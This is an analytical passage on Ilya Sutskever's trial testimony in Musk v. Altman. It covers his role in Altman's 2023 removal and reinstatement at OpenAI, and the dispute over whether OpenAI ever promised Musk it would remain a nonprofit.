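He also could no longer decide the matter with his own vote. The independent directors had needed it on Friday, but with Altman and Brockman off the board, they could outvote him. To bring Altman back, he had to help persuade or pressure at least some of the directors he had voted with.

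The same day, Sutskever wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions" (Fortune, 2023). He added that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could "to reunite the company".

Sutskever said he regretted taking part in "the board's actions," which could mean the dismissal, the unexplained announcement, the choice of Shear, or all of them together. He did not say that the accusations were false or that Altman had been honest with him, and he did not mention the memo, which the public had not yet heard of. An employee who knew only the statement might have thought he had gone along with the other directors, when he had brought them the case against Altman.

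Fortune reported that Sutskever was believed to be the ringleader of Altman's removal. It cited anonymous sources who had told Bloomberg that the two men disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit the harm. In his statement, Sutskever neither confirmed nor denied this. Toner denied part of it when she left the board, writing in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that December that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She wrote that their decision was about whether they could supervise the company.

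Sutskever voted in favour when the board reinstated Altman, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. He lost his board seat. Altman wrote that he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and hoped they would keep working together, according to another Fortune article (2023). It also reported that Musk thought Sutskever should move to Tesla or xAI.

### A move to Microsoft or a merger with Anthropic

By the time Sutskever signed, Microsoft was offering jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. Nadella testified that he had feared they would leave en masse. He wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them starting a new AI company or going to Google or xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News.

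Nadella also said that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had its stake in the technology. The work would have continued after the collapse Sutskever feared, but many of the people doing it would have moved to Microsoft, which answers to its shareholders and is not controlled by a charity. Sutskever had wanted Altman out because he thought him unfit to lead the development of AGI, so this would have been close to the worst result. Altman would probably still have been leading many of the same researchers, and OpenAI's board would have had no say over him.

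Sutskever testified that he did not know about Microsoft's plan at first, so it cannot have influenced his thinking early in the weekend. The plan was public on Monday, the day he signed.

It is harder to say how likely the collapse was. Threatening to resign is easier than resigning, and some signers may have been worried that Altman's removal had put a planned share sale, at a valuation of $86 billion, in doubt. Altman had not settled on Microsoft either. He told the jury that he was tempted by a pure research job there, but that he cared about OpenAI's mission and people and was willing to come back if conditions changed. But the employees had a real offer from a company that could afford to honor it, and some of their colleagues had already quit.

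Murati, who had supplied most of the memo's evidence and then worked for Altman's return, agreed with Sutskever about the danger to OpenAI. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco that the company would very probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技. She was defending her own conduct, and she had increased the danger by signing the letter, but she knew the staff better than any of the independent directors did.

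The other option was a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever said in his deposition that the proposal came on the Saturday or the Sunday and would have put Anthropic in charge of the merged company. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call, and a second call followed with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. Sutskever remembered the Anthropic participants as excited, but they also raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify, and the talks ended after what he called an "extremely" brief time. According to press reports in 2023, Dario Amodei refused to negotiate, which is more consistent with the quick ending than with the excitement Sutskever remembered.

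Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger led by Anthropic. When Eddy asked why, he said, "I just didn't want to." His old dispute with Dario Amodei may be part of the reason. Amodei had once asked for authority over OpenAI's research, on conditions that Sutskever thought unfair, and the merger would have given him at least as much authority as he had asked for.

He also recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of the merger, Toner most of all. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner disagreed that the other directors were supportive and wrote that she was not the one who had made the call with Anthropic happen. According to the institute's article, Sutskever had identified her as suggesting the merger. That goes further than his testimony, in which he said he did not know who had contacted whom. Their actual disagreement is about how the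 directors felt, and both accounts rest on memory.

Eddy got Sutskever to confirm that Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, whom he associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He also said he vaguely knew that Toner had once had ties to it. Together with Toner's article praising Anthropic, these answers let OpenAI suggest that a director had been ready to hand the company over to a competitor she had links to. The connection is real but weak, because it shows only that Toner moved in the same circles as Anthropic's founders, not what she said on the call.

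### Toner's remark about the mission

Sutskever testified that, at the meeting with the executives, they said OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, though he thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

The remark was at least arguable under OpenAI's structure, which put the mission ahead of investors' money, though it sounds reckless out of context. A board that could never let the company fail would have had little power over anyone who could threaten to make it fail. Toner's December statement supports the same view, although it concerns the reasons for the removal and does not mention the remark. In her post about Anthropic, she said that "this part" of the deposition was false, meaning the part about the merger. She did not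 deny the remark about the mission in the words quoted.

Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that at that point the answer was "definitely 'No' for me". So he and Toner disagreed about how bad things were, not about the principle. She thought the board should be prepared to lose the company, while he thought Altman's faults, however real, did not justify losing it. He was certain that this had been his opinion, although moments earlier he had said he could not remember how he reacted when Toner spoke.

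### Which decision was the "Hail Mary"

Reporters who covered Sutskever's testimony disagree about what he was calling a Hail Mary. In AP's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026), he was explaining why he had supported Altman's reinstatement, as the words "had I not done this, the company would have been destroyed" show. The Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* also connects the phrase to his call for Altman's return, but quotes him as saying "would be destroyed", a small difference which suggests that two people in the courtroom took separate notes. Piedmont Exedra also reported the phrase as part of his answer about why he had reversed himself.

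According to a machine-written summary of KQED's *OpenAI's "Hail Mary"*, Sutskever used the phrase "Hail Mary" to describe the decision to remove Altman. ABC7 News says more vaguely that he described "the situation" as a Hail Mary, but most readers would take this to mean the removal because the sentence is about his concerns beforehand. ABC7 also presents "I didn't want it to be destroyed" as part of his explanation for removing Altman. WIRED's headline gives the same impression by putting those words next to his role in the ouster. In the article itself, they come at the end of a remark about his attachment to OpenAI, in which he also said, "I felt like I put my life into it."

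"This" in AP's quotation refers to whatever the lawyer had just asked about, which only the official transcript would show for certain.

Even without it, the return is a much more likely meaning than the removal. Sutskever was not desperate when he acted to remove Altman. He had the votes, he thought the staff would not mind much, and nobody was threatening to leave. By Monday almost all the staff were threatening to leave, and the board had just hired a different chief executive. The three other directors could outvote Sutskever, so his signature might have achieved nothing.

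If Sutskever had meant that Altman's removal was the Hail Mary, he would have been making a more serious accusation, telling the jury that Altman was about to destroy OpenAI. Nothing in the published passages of the memo goes that far, and such a statement would have been useful to Musk's lawyers. He seems instead to have described Altman's return as what saved the company, which was more helpful to the defence.

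### His reasons for changing sides

At the deposition, Molo asked why the board had agreed to resign and restore Altman. Sutskever distinguished the board's reasons from "why I supported this" and asked which Molo meant. Molo said he would start with the board. The published excerpts break off there, at page 169, and resume at page 300, so if Sutskever explained his own reasons later that day, that testimony is not public.

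Sutskever probably still believed the memo when he backed Altman's return. He said in 2025 that he had learned no facts that changed his view, and at trial he still defended the reason for the removal. No known event of that weekend bore on whether Altman had lied. By Sunday night Murati, his main source, was working to bring Altman back, which could have shaken Sutskever's confidence in what she had told him. But if he had decided that the accusations were wrong, he would probably have said so in his public apology, since he was trying to repair his relations with people who thought the board had treated Altman unjustly.

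Another of his answers suggests that he had lowered his expectations instead. He told Eddy that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that it would be very hard for "someone who would be described as a saint" to get there. He compared the choice to one between politicians. He called this his view "right now", in October 2025, so it is not evidence of what he thought in 2023, but it does show how he could still think badly of Altman's conduct without believing that a better leader was available.

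The least flattering explanation is that Sutskever wanted to protect his equity. He owns roughly 0.8 percent of the company today. A stake of that size would have been worth nearly $700 million at the $86 billion valuation of the planned share sale, but far less if most of the staff had left. When Molo asked him at the deposition whether he had been concerned about losing his equity, he said, "I was not concerned."

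That denial covers only the Saturday Molo had asked about, two days before Sutskever signed the staff letter and before he had much reason to think that the shares were in danger. Sutskever's lawyer then offered to let him say whether he had thought he would lose value, but Molo insisted on a dollar figure, which she told Sutskever not to give. Molo never got an answer to the question she would have allowed. He later began to ask again about the fear of losing equity but withdrew the question.

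Sutskever's conduct is better evidence than his denial. He held the same shares when he voted to remove Altman just before a large share sale, which he probably would not have done if their value had been his main concern. He also opposed the merger with Anthropic, which might have kept the company going and perhaps preserved part of his stake. Money may still have been one of several considerations. By Monday, Altman's return served both Sutskever's financial interest and OpenAI's survival, and nobody can tell from his actions alone which of them motivated him.

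It is also hard to separate his own judgement from pressure by colleagues. Brockman and Pachocki had left on the first day, the executives had told him directly that the company would be destroyed, and Murati had sided with Altman. If he stayed, he might be at a nearly empty company with three directors he had not known well before that autumn. Some of this very likely affected him. But the staff's anger was also the reason the company was in danger, so he would have signed whether he gave in to it or calmly took it into account. His surprise at their reaction slightly favours the second explanation, because he had made his decision on Friday assuming that employees would not feel strongly, and by Monday he knew that they did.

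That leaves the explanation he gave in court, that he still thought Altman should not have been running OpenAI but thought its collapse would be worse. This explanation fits the most evidence. In his 2023 statement, he wrote about harm to OpenAI and reuniting it, and he withdrew no accusation. In his answer about Toner's remark, he weighed the same two things. He also lost his seat on the board and returned Altman to power over him, which he can hardly have wanted for its own sake. He stayed until the following May and gave an undramatic reason for leaving, that he had "a big new vision" which suited a new company better.

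This explanation does not address why the directors didn't tell the staff what Altman was supposed to have done. As the author of the memo, Sutskever was well placed to argue for telling them, but no published testimony shows him proposing it. Protecting Murati was a reason to keep quiet on Friday, but a much weaker one once she was openly supporting Altman. Sutskever backed Altman's removal and then his return without an explanation either time, so the employees who signed beside him still did not know why he had voted to remove Altman.

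Sutskever's criticism of the board helps explain how he could regret its actions and still defend its reasons. Besides calling the process rushed and the directors inexperienced, he said at trial that the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", WIRED reported. WIRED did not specify what the advice was. WilmerHale also faulted the board for moving too fast, but the firm's lawyers had interviewed Sutskever, so his account may have influenced that finding.

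Much of the criticism applies to Sutskever, who cast one of the four votes and had not checked his memo's stories with the people it named. In his questions, Eddy invited him to blame Toner and McCauley, who lived elsewhere or came in mainly for board meetings. But Sutskever was the director who worked alongside the staff every day, and he had expected the staff not to care.

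## Whether OpenAI promised to stay a nonprofit

Sutskever, one of OpenAI's four founders, testified that he knew of no promise that it would stay a nonprofit. Musk's case depended on showing that he had given money on that condition, so Sutskever's testimony about OpenAI's early years helped Altman, although his testimony about November 2023 hurt him.

### What Sutskever denied

Reporters disagree about how far the denial went. ABC7 News had him denying that there was ever a promise to remain a nonprofit, and Courthouse News only that he knew of one. WIRED wrote that he supported OpenAI's argument that Musk "never negotiated any special promises" when he funded it. Between them, these accounts blur three different claims:

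- Sutskever himself never promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. He could know this at first hand.
- He never heard anyone else promise it to Musk. He could know this too, but only for the meetings he attended and the emails he received.
- Nobody ever promised it to Musk. He could not know this, because Musk and Altman often dealt with each other without him.

WIRED's word "negotiated" leaves room for an assurance that Altman gave without any bargaining, which is roughly what Musk says happened.

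"Remain a nonprofit" is ambiguous as well. The nonprofit the founders set up in 2015 still exists, as the OpenAI Foundation. But after it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there, according to the judge's January 2026 order on FindLaw. OpenAI could therefore say it had kept the nonprofit, even though Musk could argue that little more than the name was left. Press accounts don't show whether Sutskever was denying a promise to preserve the charity or to keep the research inside it.

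### Why he thought OpenAI needed investors

Sutskever also explained why the founders had considered a for-profit. They wanted a "big computer" comparable to the human brain, with its billions of neurons, and it would take "a lot of dollars", Piedmont Exedra reported. According to WIRED, he told the jury that their search for donations had "reasonable success" but that the consensus was that a for-profit was the way forward.

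OpenAI's finances support his account of the scale of the problem. OpenAI received about $133 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, according to the motion in which OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to rule without a trial. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was more than seven times that amount.

Sutskever compared an ant with a cat to illustrate what the extra money had bought. A cat has thousands of times as many nerve cells in its brain as an ant and can do things that no ant can, and he thought that much larger computers had made a similar difference to OpenAI's models. The comparison explains why he thought a charity living on donations would have fallen behind.

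None of this shows what the founders told Musk. If they badly needed money, they had a reason to avoid promising to stay a nonprofit, but also a reason to keep their largest donor happy.

### The founding papers

Musk and Altman worked out much of OpenAI's original design by email, without Sutskever. In June 2015 Altman proposed a lab whose technology a foundation would own and use "for the good of the world", and Musk replied "Agree on all", according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits. In October Altman suggested that Musk commit $100 million. Musk answered that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. In November he proposed an independent charity that would put any surplus revenue into its cash reserves.

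Those emails help Musk because they show that he cared about the lab's structure before he gave it any money. But in another email that November, he told Altman it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary company). That structure is closer to what OpenAI later became than to what Musk says he insisted on.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in December 2015, gave the company's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It added that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". An amendment in April 2020 replaced the open-source clause with a looser aim of distributing the technology. The Verge quotes the looser wording as the 2015 text, but OpenAI's motion contradicts this. The difference matters because open source was one of the two conditions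 that Musk said he had attached to his gifts. But "seek to" and "when applicable" gave OpenAI wide discretion, and the published passages do not forbid a for-profit subsidiary. The wording in the certificate that most helps Musk's case is that OpenAI was not "organized for the private gain of any person".

In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that it would make sense "to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup." Open source seems unlikely to have been a strict condition of Musk's gifts if he agreed to this a month after the launch, though he could have accepted secrecy for safety and still objected to an exclusive licence for Microsoft.

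Musk never had a written contract covering his donations. When Gonzalez Rogers asked why not at a hearing in early 2025, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", according to Fortune's *Judge denies Elon Musk request block OpenAI for profit conversion* (2025). Musk did know the value of written terms. When Microsoft offered OpenAI computing power in August 2016, he wrote, "Gifts are only as good as the T&C," and asked to see the exact conditions.

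The payment records also do little to help Musk's case. The paperwork for one 2016 grant directed the money to OpenAI's "Artificial Intelligence Research Program", but research was almost all OpenAI did. Documents for his monthly payments from 2017 to 2020 describe them as "general support". OpenAI added in its motion that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no gifts with restrictions of this kind, and that Musk had access to them and did not object.

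### The 2017 talks about a for-profit

In July 2017 Brockman suggested to Musk and Sutskever that OpenAI add a for-profit for research and hardware the following year. Musk had just written that Chinese competition might be another reason "to change course".

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to Musk's court filings, reproduces notes of a call that September. Musk said they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was a B-corp or C-corp. A B-corp, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Musk's lawyers had quoted the phrase about philanthropy but left out "B-corp or C-corp", and the judge likewise wrote in the order that he insisted OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". The fuller notes show that he was describing a for-profit, although he also said the nonprofit should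 still exist "in some form".

Sutskever said on the call that he would prefer a new entity "beholden to the mission". He had "no opinion" on keeping the nonprofit as long as the main organisation had something fundamentally philanthropic about it. At trial, he said the mission was "larger than the structure". He had held much the same view nine years earlier, before he had billions of dollars at stake, so he did not make it up for the jury.

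Musk soon texted Zilis and others that they should get going on the OpenAI B-corp, "as I promised Greg and Ilya". A public benefit corporation called OpenAI, Inc. was formed on 15 September 2017.

The founders then had to divide the shares. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, sent Musk a table that Birchall described as a proposal from Sutskever and Brockman. It gave Musk 51.20 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each, which left 15.77 percent for employees. OpenAI says Musk had told the other founders that he needed and deserved a majority. The table fits that account, but it also shows Sutskever offering Musk the majority that Sutskever later told the jury Musk had demanded.

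The founders found it harder to agree on control. Sutskever suggested three board seats for Musk and one for each of the other founders, giving Musk half the votes. Musk wanted four of seven seats, a majority. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or more. He told jurors that his majority stake would also have shrunk quickly as other investors joined, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

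Sutskever and Brockman did not trust this. They wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control whatever his current intentions. They pointed out that he had said he hated being a chief executive, yet insisted on the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. They offered to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire, but would not risk an "AGI dictatorship".

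Their email strongly supports Sutskever's testimony that the talks failed over control. Its published passages don't show either the writers or Musk objecting to profit. But the email also shows that Sutskever was describing to the jury a dispute in which he had opposed Musk. Musk also had a more sympathetic reason than greed for wanting control. Zilis told Birchall that August that Musk wanted it "to prevent this from going squirrely".

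### The assurances Musk received

Musk replied to Sutskever and Brockman on 20 September 2017 that this was "the final straw". He told them they could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding them until they made "a firm commitment to stay". He received several assurances over the next four months, but Sutskever could have known about only some of them.

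| When | What Musk heard | From whom | Could Sutskever know at first hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2017 | "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" | Altman, by email | Yes, he was on the email exchange |
| September 2017 | Altman was "great with keeping non-profit" | Altman, through Zilis | Not from her email, which went to Musk |
| September 2017 | Brockman "would like to continue with the non-profit structure" | Brockman, through Zilis | Not from her email, which went to Musk |
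| November 2017 | They wanted more results in the nonprofit and to raise funds there | Brockman and Sutskever | Yes, he took part |
| January 2018 | OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit" | Brockman | Unclear |
| Not reported | OpenAI would remain a nonprofit | Altman, by Musk's testimony | No sign that he was present |

Sutskever very probably saw Altman's email, so he can't have meant that nobody ever told Musk anything encouraging. He must have thought that being "enthusiastic" about a structure was different from promising to keep it, unless he had forgotten the message. OpenAI made the same distinction in its motion when it called the 2017 statements "expressions of present feeling".

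That is a fair description of Altman's email, and "try its best" is not a guarantee either. But Musk had just said that his money depended on a commitment, so he could reasonably have taken an enthusiastic answer seriously. Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026) reports that at a January 2026 hearing, the judge said there was "plenty of evidence" suggesting that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure. She was deciding only whether Musk's case should go to trial.

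The "firm commitment to stay" that Musk wanted may have been a promise from Sutskever and Brockman not to leave, rather than a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. According to OpenAI, Zilis told the two men in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some time and signing an agreement not to poach staff. They considered this but never accepted. If this is right, Musk asked Sutskever for a promise and did not get one, so Sutskever's denial would be accurate about his own conduct. That would not establish what Altman told Musk privately.

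### Brockman's private notes

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes before the trial and treated them as some of their best evidence. On 6 November 2017, after a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that they "truly want the b-corp". Earlier in the same entry, he wrote that Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but "can be made happy in the non-profit world". Sutskever's testimony that a for-profit was the consensus therefore slightly oversimplifies the position in late 2017, when a for-profit was favoured but a well-funded nonprofit was still acceptable.

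The notes also show less urgency about money than his testimony did. Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and wrote that more money would not make them move faster at that point. The $150 million was still more than four times OpenAI's 2017 revenue.

Brockman then wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He reasoned that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as Brockman worrying about how to hide a secret plan. OpenAI says he was explaining why he and Sutskever could not accept Musk's terms. OpenAI's reading is more natural, because Brockman is unlikely to have argued against making a commitment he had already made.

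A later line from Brockman is harder for OpenAI to explain. He could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and he predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". They would have hidden that they still wanted a for-profit, "just without him". OpenAI says this preference was no secret and that they had shared it with Musk and his staff. If that were the whole truth, Brockman would have had no reason to expect that Musk could correctly call them dishonest.

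After a meeting with Musk, Brockman added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. He evidently felt that they owed Musk something. But he objected to leaving Musk out, which suggests that he did not think they had promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Molo questioned Brockman at trial about another entry, in which Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time of the trial, his stake was worth almost $30 billion. The entry is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about money, but it doesn't show what anyone had promised.

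The notes reflect fairly well on Sutskever. Brockman wrote that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to make the nonprofit work. In November the two of them told Musk that they wanted to raise funds in the nonprofit, and they then tried to do so. OpenAI did not announce its for-profit subsidiary until 16 months later.

### Musk's case and OpenAI's reply

Musk relied on both Altman's reassurance and his own original choice of a nonprofit. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026) covered his testimony about the reassurance. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reported him saying that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and "specifically chose not to". When Savitt asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI if the structure mattered so much, Musk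 answered, "I did. I created OpenAI," according to The Mendocino Voice.

Explaining the 2017 negotiations, he told jurors that the others had gone back on what they had agreed and really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible. By his account, he had been willing to change the arrangement on terms he could accept, and when those terms fell through, he expected the original arrangement to continue. That position is coherent, because a donor can discuss releasing a charity from a condition without releasing it.

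Musk also had to explain why he kept paying OpenAI's rent after it announced the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Asked about limits on investors' profits, he said, "It depends on how high the cap is," and that with a very high cap OpenAI was really a for-profit (Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026)). This was one of his better points, since the judge's order puts the cap "north of $250 billion". She found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or told him that nearly all the charity's assets had moved. Altman did tell him that investors "should never expect a profit".

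Musk wanted the jury to believe that OpenAI's donors had not meant to fund a for-profit business, and an outsider had also formed that impression. In March 2018, when Altman shared plans for a commercial venture with Microsoft, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort in order to build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no part in the donations and was guessing, but he wrote this six years before the lawsuit.

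In October 2022, after reading about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Musk texted Altman that it was "a bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad." He did not deny that there had been a promise, as he might have if he thought Musk was inventing one. But he was trying to calm an angry former partner, and he reminded Musk that he had turned down OpenAI's offer of equity in the capped-profit company.

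OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit all along, provided that he ran it. Altman told the jury that the founders thought no single person should control AGI, Ruwitch reported. According to OpenAI, Musk said he needed full control because he had suffered from lacking it before, and when the founders discussed who would succeed him, he talked about his children controlling AGI. In early 2018 he argued that Tesla was the only path with any hope of competing with Google. He did not respond when Altman sent him the terms for the new subsidiary that August. Birchall, who saw the terms, called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

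Altman denied promising that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that there was never a promise to remain one "forever", PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reported. That is easier to defend than a denial of any promise at all, because it would be true even if OpenAI had promised to stay a nonprofit for the next year or two, which could still have persuaded Musk to keep paying.

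Documents from 2017 support OpenAI's account of Musk's motives. He demanded that OpenAI remain a nonprofit only after his co-founders had challenged his control of the for-profit. This makes it less likely that he had considered nonprofit status essential from the start, but Altman could still have reassured him about it later.

### Why one founder's denial could not settle it

Savitt treated Sutskever's answer as fatal to Musk's claim of a charitable trust. Musk had no written agreement, so he needed to show that the founders had shared an understanding about his money. Sutskever, a founder whom Musk's own lawyers had called as a witness, remembered no such understanding.

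But a charitable trust depends on the intention the donor shows, not on a promise from the charity. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026) reports that the judge gave jurors the example of a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease. A hospital that accepts such a gift must use it for that research, even if nobody there says "I promise". So even if Sutskever was right that no one promised Musk anything, Musk could still have created a trust.

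A promise to stay a nonprofit would have been useful evidence of what both sides understood. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* distinguishes a contract among a charity's founders, which is rare, from an agreement between a donor and the charity about how it will use a gift. Musk originally alleged a contract among the founders, but he gave up his last contract claim in October 2025. Sutskever's denial that there was a promise would have damaged the founders' contract claim more than it damaged the trust claim.

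The timing of the assurances is also a problem for Musk. Birchall held back the usual $5 million quarterly donation in August 2017, a month before Altman emailed that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk's donations other than rent and four Tesla cars, about two-thirds of his $38 million, all came before that email, and Altman could not have attached a condition to them later. His assurances might help to show what Musk had intended earlier, or explain why Musk kept paying the rent, but a trust over the earlier gifts would have to rest on what Musk made clear when he gave them.

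In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" but wrote that whether Musk had created a trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also noted evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. The jury never answered the question because it decided the case on the time limit, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

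Sutskever was not a particularly good witness on whether OpenAI had promised to stay a nonprofit. In the published emails of early 2016, Musk agreed with Altman to give $20 million a year for three years, and their colleagues Chris Clark and Ronald Gong discussed how to route the money. Sutskever was not on that exchange. Altman, Clark and Gong were better placed than he was to know whether Musk had attached any conditions.
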